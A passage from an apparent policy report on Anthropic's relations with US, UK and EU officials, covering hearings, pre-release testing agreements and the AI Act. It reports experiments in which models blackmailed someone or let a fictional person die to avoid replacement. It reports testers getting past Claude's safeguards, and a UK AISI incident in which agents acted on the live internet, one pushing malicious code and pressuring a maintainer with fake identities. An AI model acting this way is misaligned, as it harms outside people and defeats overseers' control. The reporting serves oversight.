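Members were more interested in the blackmail than in most of Clark's requests. Neal Dunn, a Republican, asked whether he should be worried. Clark told him not to be, because American companies do such research and publish it, increasingly with government help. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, brought up another Anthropic experiment, in which a model let a fictional person die to avoid being replaced. In *Congress Asks Better Questions* (thezvi), the AI policy analyst Peter Wildeford called the hearing the most serious discussion of human-level AI in the history of Congress.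 But Krishnamoorthi had opened it with a clip from *The Matrix*, so he already knew the idea of losing control of AI before Clark testified. He also recalled an earlier meeting at which Clark told members about entering his own diary into Claude.

Two of Clark's answers were softer than Amodei's had been in 2023. One was to Dusty Johnson, a Republican, who asked whether attention to safety could make America lose the AI race. Clark said Anthropic had so far seen no trade-off, and compared safety research to the airbags and seat belts that help sell cars. Amodei had told the Senate that rigorous standards might slow the whole field.

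Ro Khanna, a Democrat, then asked whether some high-risk uses of AI should face mandatory third-party checks. Clark said it was "too early" because experts first had to design tests and agree on them, ideally within a year. Amodei had also thought the science of testing was immature, but he had asked Congress to fund it and to make tests compulsory. Under Clark's plan, Congress might not have begun to consider a mandate until a few months before the date by which Clark thought powerful AI could arrive.

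Ashley Hinson, a Republican, also asked Clark how Anthropic managed conflicts of interest, noting that several of its senior staff had worked for the Biden administration or Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research. Clark said that the company employed people from many backgrounds and wanted to win the race with reliable technology. He did not describe any procedure for handling conflicts.

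### Two hearings in December 2025

Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, testified to a Senate Foreign Relations subcommittee in early December. Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and the tools for making them the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China catch up. He also said the Biden administration, in which he had served, had not acted decisively or quickly enough. Anthropic buys chips on a large scale, which gives it some insight into how a shortage would hold back a rival. But former officials and independent analysts made the same argument, and Chhabra's expertise came partly from government.

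Later that month, Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous capabilities, appeared before two House Homeland Security subcommittees. The committee had asked Amodei to testify after Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude for espionage. Because the attackers had used its product, Anthropic had evidence that no research institute could have produced, but it was also partly responsible for the problem it was explaining.

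### What happened to the requests?

Blumenthal already favoured mandatory testing, Anthropic's most ambitious request, before Amodei spoke in 2023. Blumenthal's opening statement listed licensing, independent testing and auditing, and transparency among the rules he thought both parties could support. Amodei did not give Blumenthal the idea of testing, but may have strengthened the case for it.

The two senators' first AI bill would instead have denied AI companies the protection of Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. Tech Policy Press' *US Senate Judiciary Hearing on Oversight of A.I* linked the bill to the subcommittee's September hearing, whose witnesses included executives from Microsoft and Nvidia. Blumenthal and Hawley later proposed compulsory government evaluation of advanced models in September 2025, three months after Clark,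 Anthropic's witness, had told the House that a mandate was premature. Congress had still passed no general testing requirement in July 2026, when Amodei's three years ended.

His request for research funding had mixed results. The National Science Foundation began a pilot of the National AI Research Resource in January 2024, but the proposal was older than his testimony and had many supporters. At the 2025 hearing, Jill Tokuda, a Democrat, said NIST had faced cuts of more than $325 million and up to a fifth of its staff. When she asked Clark whether this concerned him, he praised NIST's work on standards and measurement but did not criticise the cuts.

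On China, the House committee mostly wanted Clark's support for bills its members had already written. The committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, had introduced a bill to track the location of advanced chips. On the day of the hearing, he and Krishnamoorthi introduced another to stop federal agencies from using Chinese and Russian AI models. When Krishnamoorthi asked about the second bill's central idea, Clark called it "eminently sensible" but said Anthropic would want to read the details, so he had evidently not helped to draft it.

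Anthropic and the committee agreed, but that did not give Anthropic control over export policy. In December 2025, within days of Chhabra's testimony, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China. These chips were far more powerful than those Nvidia had previously been allowed to export there.

Other witnesses have also cited Anthropic's claims. Mahmood (2026) told the House China committee in April that Anthropic, Google and xAI had all accused Chinese companies of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Mahmood used these accusations to support his own argument, and his citing Anthropic is not evidence that a legislator changed a bill.

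Congress's votes matched Anthropic's advice most closely on state AI laws. In June 2025, Congress was considering a moratorium on state regulation of AI. Clark told the House committee that he wanted a federal framework, but that without one the country should keep the option of acting through the states. Seth Moulton, a Democrat, said he hoped his colleagues would consider this when they voted. Six days later, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from a budget bill. Anthropic's opposition is unlikely to have decided the result, given the large margin and the campaign against the moratorium by many state officials from both parties.

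## What does the US government get from testing Anthropic's models before release?

When Amodei warned senators in 2023 that AI might soon help people make biological weapons, they had no way to check his evidence. A year later, a government institute gained access to Anthropic's models and could run its own tests. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to this without any law requiring it, and the arrangement has outlasted a change of president and a public quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Officials have learned things from the tests that they could not easily have learned otherwise, and Anthropic has repaired its safeguards because of them. There is no public evidence that the tests have ever delayed a release.

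### The 2024 agreements

On 29 August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute announced a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic and another with OpenAI. These written statements of how the parties would cooperate were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). NIST, the standards agency that houses the institute, outlined the terms in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute would receive major new models before and after their public release, and would work with the companies on ways to measure capabilities and risks and to reduce the risks. It also planned to suggest safety improvements, in collaboration with its British counterpart.

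NIST did not publish the MoUs. A spokesperson cited "commercial sensitivities", according to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing*. Outsiders therefore don't know how long the agreements were meant to last, which models counted as "major", or how long before release testers would get them. They also don't know whether testers could examine a model's internals or only send it questions.

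The most important unknown is what would happen if the testers found something alarming. The MoUs weren't binding, so the institute probably could not have forced Anthropic to delay a release. Anthropic could still have promised to delay one, but only someone who has read the MoUs can say whether it did.

### A published test

In November 2024, the US and British institutes published a detailed account of one joint test, of an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic had released four weeks earlier. Models have improved so much since then that the scores are out of date, but the account is still a good guide to how such a test works and how much it can establish.

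According to the technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), staff first tried their tests on a practice set of tasks and looked for faults that might make the model seem weaker than it was. They corrected those faults, ran the full set and reviewed the results. For comparison, they also tested the previous version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview.

In many of the tests, the model worked as an agent. It received a task and a list of software tools, then proposed commands one at a time. The testers' software ran each command on an isolated virtual computer and returned the result before the model proposed the next. In the hacking challenges, the model usually had to find a string of text hidden in a target system. The testers gave it ten attempts at each challenge and counted one success as a pass, because a real attacker could also keep trying.

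These were the main results for hacking, software and AI development:

| Test | Upgraded Claude | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public hacking challenges | 32.5% | 35% |
| UK: 29 hacking tasks at the level of a technical non-expert | 90% | 82% |
| UK: 14 hacking tasks at the level of a cybersecurity apprentice | 36% | 29% |
| US: improving a machine-learning model (100% = best human improvement) | 57% | 48% |
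| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% |

Some of these gaps mean very little. On the 14 apprentice-level tasks, the difference between 36% and 29% is about one task. The institutes measured uncertainty using the standard error, which is roughly 13 percentage points for a score of 36% on 14 tasks. They warned against using the figures to rank models.

The biology test showed US AISI that testing the model without specialised tools would have understated what a well-equipped user could do with it. The agency asked the model more than 1,100 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. Without tools, the model did significantly worse than human experts on everything except reading tables. With tools for analysing DNA and protein sequences, it slightly outperformed the experts on sequence questions.

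Even so, the published biology results are weak evidence for or against Amodei's warning, because US AISI tested ordinary research skills, not knowledge of weapons, and UK AISI withheld its biology findings. Governments may therefore have learned more from the tests than the public did.

Both institutes found they could usually get around Claude's built-in refusals, sometimes with publicly known methods that had already worked on the previous version. UK AISI concluded that the safeguards would not reliably stop a determined user. Anthropic heard the initial findings before it released the model, and the institutes described no change it made in response. There is still a case for releasing it, because the older version was already public and had similar weaknesses, other companies' models could be bypassed too, and the tests did not cover protections outside the model.

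NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes its findings as preliminary because the testers had limited time and resources. In the technical report, the institutes also told readers not to treat the results as a sign that the model was safe or suitable for release. They expected users to find techniques the testers had missed.

### Weaknesses that Anthropic fixed

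Anthropic later gave the testers much deeper access. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the testers' work on "constitutional classifiers", Anthropic's system for detecting and blocking attempts to get around a model's safeguards. CAISI (formerly US AISI) and UK AISI tested several versions of the system on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release.

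The testers received models with full safeguards, models with none, and documents explaining how the safeguards worked and which weaknesses Anthropic already knew about. They could see the classifiers' scores while they worked, so they could judge how close an attack had come to succeeding. At critical times, they were in touch with Anthropic every day.

Government testers found several ways past Anthropic's classifiers, and Anthropic said it had used the findings to strengthen them. One attack exposed a weakness so general that Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of just blocking that attack. This is the clearest public example of a US government test changing an Anthropic product.

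However, most of the detail comes from Anthropic. Two weeks later, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirmed that CAISI's work had led to "concrete security improvements", but referred readers to the companies' own posts for details. OpenAI had published its account, *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), on the same day as Anthropic. CyberScoop reported that the work at OpenAI had revealed two new vulnerabilities. Anthropic gave no figures for how much harder its safeguards had become to defeat, and said that testers had found some of the weaknesses only after release.

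### From US AISI to CAISI

When the Trump administration renamed US AISI in 2025, observers expected the institute to shift its focus from AI safety to speeding up AI development, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Testing continued, but officials gave different reasons for doing it. In 2024, the institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, had said the testing agreements would advance the science of AI safety. Under Trump, NIST cited protecting American companies from security risks and understanding international competition in AI.

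On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with three more developers: Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. The agency said in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that it had renegotiated the earlier partnerships to reflect the administration's priorities. A spokesperson told Axios that the Anthropic and OpenAI partnerships were continuing under updated MoUs.

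By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that developers had not released. Developers often supplied versions with reduced safeguards or none, so that testers could measure what a model could do as well as what it would refuse to do. The agreements also allowed testing in classified settings, and experts from across the government could take part. But NIST did not list the models, so the public can't tell how many were Anthropic's or what the testers found.

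The updated agreement with Anthropic came after the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk in February, and the Commerce Department was still testing its models in May. Officials evidently wanted access to the models whatever they thought of the company. They also wanted access to xAI's models, so having a frontier model seems to have mattered more than a reputation for caution, as it had in 2023.

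### Who gains from the tests?

Testing lets officials check what companies tell them. It also gives them experience they can use to evaluate models whose developers have not agreed to testing. For example, CAISI has published an evaluation of China's DeepSeek. This experience reduces the risk of regulatory capture that Clark raised at the UN, though the testers still rely partly on documents from Anthropic to learn how its safeguards work.

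Anthropic gains expertise that it would struggle to find elsewhere. In its 2025 post, it singled out governments' knowledge of cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and how hostile groups might attack. Its staff also get to know officials who may later write or enforce rules on testing.

People have also moved between the two organisations. Kelly later joined Anthropic, and Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, became director of CAISI in 2026 but was reportedly pushed out after four days. Critics could reasonably see these moves as a sign that CAISI was too close to a company whose models it tests, though Burns's quick exit suggests that a link to Anthropic had become a liability in Washington.

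Anthropic can also cite the tests as a credential. Its *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum*, which accompanied the upgraded Sonnet, mentions the joint evaluation, and its *Voluntary commitments* lists CAISI among the company's outside evaluators. Anthropic does not claim in either passage that the government approved a model, but a customer who reads that government experts tested Claude may assume that it passed. The 2024 test had no pass mark, and the institutes had warned against drawing that conclusion.

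### Can a company set the terms of its own test?

A company that volunteers for testing can decide which models to submit, when, and how much to reveal, and it can also stop participating. Testers who need its permission may hesitate to publish anything that would embarrass it.

Some of this criticism is older than the US agreements. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a forum post from June 2024, argued that UK AISI had probably received only the shallowest access to the original version of that model, because Anthropic would have advertised anything deeper. If so, users with more time might find dangerous abilities that the testers had missed. Anthropic's 2025 account largely answers the complaint about depth, but the company granted that access voluntarily and could withdraw it. In September 2026, Ross Kelly reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic had declined for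 the second time in a month to submit a model for testing, this time by UK AISI.

The secrecy of the MoUs also looks harder to justify now that Anthropic has disclosed the terms of a similar arrangement. In October 2026, it agreed to give six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, roughly the same access as its own risk team. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, METR will publish its analysis, and Anthropic can ask it to remove only information in categories defined in advance. METR will not have access to user data, legal material or details of model architecture. If Anthropic can disclose those terms without giving away trade secrets, NIST could presumably publish at least how long its agreement lasts and the rules on delay.

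Defenders of the voluntary system reply that there was no legal alternative. Trump had revoked Biden's order on reporting test results, and CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* noted that Congress had still not passed a federal AI law by October 2026. Without the MoUs, testers would have had to wait for each release and use the same product as everyone else. A company might also be more willing to share its known weaknesses with testers who cannot punish it.

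This is a convincing reason for the institute to have signed, but it doesn't justify relying indefinitely on voluntary testing, which Amodei himself wants to replace. On 30 November 2026, he called for compulsory tests by government agencies or licensed third parties. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he argued that a single company backing out of its voluntary commitments would be enough to endanger the public. A bill that Anthropic had drafted by October would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a model that posed an imminent risk of certain catastrophes. Nothing on the public record suggests that the MoUs give CAISI a comparable power.

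### Has testing delayed or changed a release?

The US government has interrupted one Anthropic release, but did so outside the testing agreements. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners. Three days later, the government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it could comply only by switching both models off for all customers.

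Amazon gave the warning after its researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*. The directive drew its legal authority from export controls, and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* called it the first known American use of those controls on a model of this kind.

The two sides disagreed about whether Anthropic could have avoided the order. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, claimed the administration acted only after Amodei refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*. Anthropic said the government's letter gave no specific details about the security concern.

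CAISI did have a role in Fable 5's return. Anthropic added new safeguards, and the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers had tested the safeguards and called them "extraordinarily strong" (Infosecurity Magazine, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). That endorsement is much more useful than the cautious 2024 report, although Anthropic itself made it public.

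*Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that when the product returned, Anthropic now blocked some cybersecurity questions and sent them to a less capable model, and that users complained it was also restricting ordinary coding and biology questions. Newsday reported that Mythos 5 came back only for American organisations that the government had approved. Anthropic also promised to work more closely with the government on testing before release.

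The government also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners at first, Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, whose publisher disclosed a link to Amazon's board, described the government's preview of GPT-5.6 as mandatory. It also objected to unpredictable intervention and warned that regulatory capture could let only a few models get through. The president also issued an executive order on AI that June. By the summer, developers had a strong reason to cooperate with testers, because they had seen the government force a rival's product off the market.

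Anthropic announced another delay in November 2026, this one voluntary. InfoCom reported that Anthropic had postponed the start of training on its next frontier model from November to January to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) instead described a pause in the general release of new advanced models. According to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), Amodei said that no security incident had caused the delay and that he might extend it if he was not satisfied with progress by January. None of these accounts attributes the decision to a government test.

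## How did Anthropic's relations with UK and EU authorities develop?

Britain relied on Anthropic's goodwill for access to its models, while the European Union passed a law. For most of 2026, British officials had better access. UK AISI tested Anthropic's most capable hacking model before release, while the EU's cybersecurity agency spent months negotiating to use it. But in September, Anthropic launched a new version without letting UK AISI test it first, and the institute had no legal power to object.

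### From a promise to a first test

In May 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met Amodei and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind in Downing Street. A few weeks later, Sunak announced that the three companies would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety. Developers backed a similar plan at the Bletchley summit that November. Neither pledge came with detailed public terms, so outsiders could not tell which models the companies had promised to share or how early.

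In April 2024, Politico reported that most of the leading companies, including Anthropic, had not given the institute their newest models before release. Anthropic had launched Claude 3 the month before. Clark told Politico that pre-deployment testing was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. It is difficult because testers need secure access and enough time, and companies often settle their launch dates late. But Anthropic could have foreseen these problems when it supported the plan at Bletchley.

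That June, Anthropic gave UK AISI the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the first known pre-release test of a Claude model. The institute shared its results with its American counterpart, and the two tested the upgraded version together that autumn. UK AISI got access about two months before the US institute announced its own agreement with Anthropic.

### The 2025 memorandum

Sunak's Conservatives lost power in July 2024, but the relationship continued under Labour. On 13 February 2025, Amodei and the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, signed the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), which was mainly about using AI to improve public services and the economy. The two sides planned to explore how Claude could help people find government information online. They also hoped to work together on scientific research, supply chains and support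 for start-ups, and to use Anthropic's data on how people use Claude at work.

In the MoU's one paragraph on safety testing, the department and Anthropic agreed to continue their research with UK AISI on models' capabilities and security risks. They set no deadline for Anthropic to hand over a model and did not promise access before release. The MoU was voluntary and not legally binding, and it did not commit the government to buying anything.

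The technology department later selected Anthropic to help build and pilot an assistant for GOV.UK, starting with advice for people looking for work. The department was therefore overseeing UK AISI while also promoting and using Anthropic's technology. This gave officials a reason to avoid embarrassing the company, although UK AISI's later reports do not suggest that the institute held back.

Sunak became a senior adviser to Anthropic in 2025. *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* records that the vetting committee considered his dealings with the company as prime minister. His new job can't explain access that Anthropic had granted before he took it, but critics could reasonably worry about what other ministers might expect after leaving office.

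Parliament has had trouble finding out how much access UK AISI gets. In January 2026, a parliamentarian asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute their latest models before release, as Google DeepMind had with Gemini 3. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government did not give a "running commentary" on testing, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

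### A simulated attack on a company network

Ministers were more forthcoming about Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and considered too dangerous for general release. According to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister told the House of Lords in June that UK AISI was one of only a handful of organisations that had access to both Mythos and Fable before their release.

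The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) described its April tests in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The hardest test that Mythos Preview completed was "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a corporate network. It has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it, and AISI estimated that a person would need about 20 hours to finish them. The model worked alone, using up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

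Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It also solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking challenges. Less than 18 months earlier, the two institutes had reported that the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet could solve only about a third of the British institute's apprentice-level challenges.

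In May, UK AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). With so few attempts, a rise from three to six could easily be chance. The newer version also completed a second simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, which is better evidence of progress because the earlier version had failed to complete it.

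The simulated network in these tests had no defenders watching for intruders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business systems once it had access to the network, but UK AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. By June, CNA's *EU has had productive meetings with Anthropic over possible future access* had described some experts' early fears about the model as apparently overstated.

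Anthropic has an obvious interest in calling a security tool it sells extraordinarily powerful, so UK AISI's evaluation gave outsiders better evidence than the company's own word. The institute confirmed much of the claim and identified where the evidence stopped. It also used its results to revise its wider view of the threat, which is good evidence of credibility. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that the institute had estimated in February that AI's hacking capabilities were doubling every 4.7 months, and that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded that pace.

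City AM's *AI security officials test Anthropic cyber threat* reported in April that leaders from the Bank of England, the Treasury, the financial regulator and the National Cyber Security Centre were expected to meet to discuss Mythos. A less capable model would hardly have prompted such a meeting, but the meeting is not evidence that Anthropic changed policy.

### An unwelcome result

UK AISI's next major finding was much less flattering. In July 2026, it compared two simulated networks by running seven models as agents on a hacking challenge, for a total of 122 runs. To measure the models' full capabilities, the institute turned off the developers' filters against hacking and gave the agents internet access.

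On 28 July, the AI Security Institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of the test systems. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert and then reviewed them. According to the institute's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 runs had taken 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

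In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said it had never seen risks from autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting.

The count of 17 to two exaggerates the difference between the models, because most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort. Counting runs is fairer. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). Even those runs were not fully independent, since one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

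UK AISI also accepted part of the blame. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people, and the institute had no real-time monitoring for such behaviour. It also could not tell how far the agents believed they were in a fictional scenario. But the faulty prompt does not explain every case, because some agents behaved this way even with the instructions they needed.

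The institute published its findings on 4 August, a week after the alert. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) noted that they added to a growing series of similar disclosures. Anthropic had admitted in July that its models had hacked three organisations during tests, so the problem was already public. Still, UK AISI needed Anthropic's permission to test, and it published a damaging result about one of the company's leading models and named Anthropic. This is the best available evidence against the worry that voluntary testers will keep quiet to protect their access.

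### Access withdrawn and partly restored

Four weeks later, on 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without giving it to UK AISI first. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times, reported that similar American organisations had received it. Anthropic did not respond to ITPro's request for comment.

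Anthropic more likely withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI out of caution about sharing it abroad than to punish the institute for its report, though the timing might suggest punishment. The institute said in a letter that Anthropic had told it no organisation outside the United States had access to the model, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The EU did not get it either. Washington had cut off foreign access to the previous model, Mythos 5, for a time in June, which gave Anthropic reason to be careful.

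American policy cannot explain everything, though, because OpenAI let UK AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its release at around the same time. Companies could apparently still share leading models with the institute then. Later that month, the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to let US officials review new models before British testers received them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quoted the justification, "Because they're American companies". Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that some in Britain already feared that Washington alone would end up reviewing frontier AI.

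In October, the US government reversed its request after Narayan lobbied it, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Narayan announced that UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models but named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, so it was unclear whether the institute had received Mythos 5.1. Asked by reporters how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

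### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, does not depend on this kind of permission. It applies to any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A general-purpose model is one that can perform many different tasks, as Claude can. Its developer must:

- keep technical documentation and give it to regulators on request;
- give businesses that build on the model the information they need;
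- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

Developers of the most powerful models have further duties because these models could cause "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society. The law presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, the EU's executive. It must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft and attack.

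These are broad instructions. The Act does not say, for example, how a company should test whether a model could help someone make biological weapons, or how much risk is too much. The Commission therefore organised the drafting of the GPAI Code, a voluntary code of practice that companies can follow to show they comply with the Act. Independent experts wrote it after consulting companies, academics, civil-society groups and others. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) calls this a "multi-stakeholder process". Bengio, who had testified beside Amodei in 2023, chaired the group on technical measures to reduce risk. Model developers could comment on drafts and had separate workshops with the chairs.

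The experts produced three drafts before the Commission published the final Code on 10 July 2025, about two months late. The law firm Paul, Weiss stressed that the Code creates no legal duties of its own. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Under it, a company writes a framework for assessing and limiting severe risks, decides in advance what level of risk is acceptable, and sends the Commission a report on each new model.

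### Why Anthropic signed

Anthropic announced on 21 July 2025 that it intended to sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. It argued that developers should have to document how they find and reduce risks, but should be free to change their methods as they learn. It cited its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it had revised several times, as an example. It also wanted industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, which it helped found, to play a major part in developing common standards.

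Anthropic said that the Code's safety frameworks built on its own RSP. The two are clearly similar, since both require a company to link a model's dangerous capabilities to specific safeguards. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published similar policies before the drafting began, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies had promised to write them. Anthropic's early example may have helped make such frameworks normal, but showing that it influenced the Code itself would require evidence that the drafters changed a passage at Anthropic's request.

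Signing was also less of a burden for Anthropic than it would have been for a company with no such policy. It brought legal advantages too, as signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. Anthropic was not unusual in signing, since OpenAI had committed before it did and Google followed.

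PPC Land reported that Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice, citing legal uncertainties. Meta still had to obey the Act but would have to prove its compliance in another way. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It called other parts "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and said the copyright rules went too far, according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Companies with frontier models therefore responded differently to the same text, so being at the frontier does not by itself make a company favour regulation.

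The Code also shows how a legal framework can add to a company's own promises. Anthropic could drop the RSP's pause requirement on its own, but signatories of the Code's safety chapter still commit to proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. This check is limited because each company sets its own standard of acceptable risk and makes the first judgement about whether a model meets it, though the Commission can challenge both.

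### Five months of negotiations over Mythos

The AI Act did not give EU officials access to Mythos Preview. When Anthropic announced the model in April 2026, it limited access to participants in Project Glasswing, a programme in which vetted organisations used Mythos to find and fix security flaws before attackers could exploit them. Most of these organisations were American companies. In The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*, former Commission official Paul Timmers said that distributing such models selectively could have "quite an impact on technology sovereignty in Europe".

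The Commission and Anthropic held four or five meetings with little progress, and Commission officials eventually flew to San Francisco to make their case, according to The Next Web. In May, Anthropic declined to meet members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that OpenAI had meanwhile offered the Commission access to its own new model.

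In late May, Anthropic offered to let ENISA join Project Glasswing, which would make it the first EU body to get Mythos, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). But they still had to agree on how ENISA would keep the model secure. They also had to settle how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems when European bodies used Mythos, as heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos* reported. This question was awkward for ENISA because the agency is responsible for protecting those systems.

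Washington's June ban on foreign access then complicated the talks. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) says the EU lost its access within days of the offer. But ENISA had been saying that the conditions were still under negotiation, so the EU probably lost an offer of access rather than access it already had.

ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in September, five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. There is no public evidence that any EU body used the Preview version. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) and other reports say that the agency did not get Mythos 5.1 and that neither side published the terms. By then, ENISA already had access to two OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra, according to Newman's *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos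 5 AI model* (2026).

### The Commission's new powers

ENISA wanted Mythos to help defend European systems. The Commission's AI Office is responsible for enforcing the AI Act. The Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later (Claims Journal, *EU Code of Practice to Help Form AI Rules*, 2025).

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to send developers binding requests for information. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information needed, and a deadline. A developer that ignores a request or gives misleading answers risks a fine. If the information is not enough, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can demand access to the model through its programming interface or other means, including source code. It can then order the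 developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. Three percent of Anthropic's revenue from the first half of 2026 alone would be about $489 million.

These powers generally apply only once a company puts a model on the EU market, and a signatory of the Code normally sends its report on a model by then, not months before. A preview that Anthropic gave mainly to American companies may therefore have fallen outside the Act, although it worried European officials because others could use the model first.

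### Access by invitation and access by law

| | UK AISI | ENISA | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for access | Voluntary agreement | Anthropic's offer | AI Act |
| What officials can get | Some models before release, with safeguards turned off for testing | Mythos 5, after its release | Documents and, since August 2026, compulsory information and evaluations |
| If Anthropic refuses | No legal penalty | No legal penalty | Fines and orders to restrict or withdraw the model |

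So far, access by invitation has given officials more knowledge of what Anthropic's models can do than legislation has. UK AISI has tested the models repeatedly, sometimes before release, and has published results that few other public bodies could have produced. This does not mean that invitation works better than legislation, because ENISA's access was also by invitation, and it came late and on narrower terms. UK AISI had a large technical staff and several years of experience with the companies, and Anthropic had more to gain from its help. CEPA, a Washington think tank, credits UK AISI with evaluating more than 30 frontier models.

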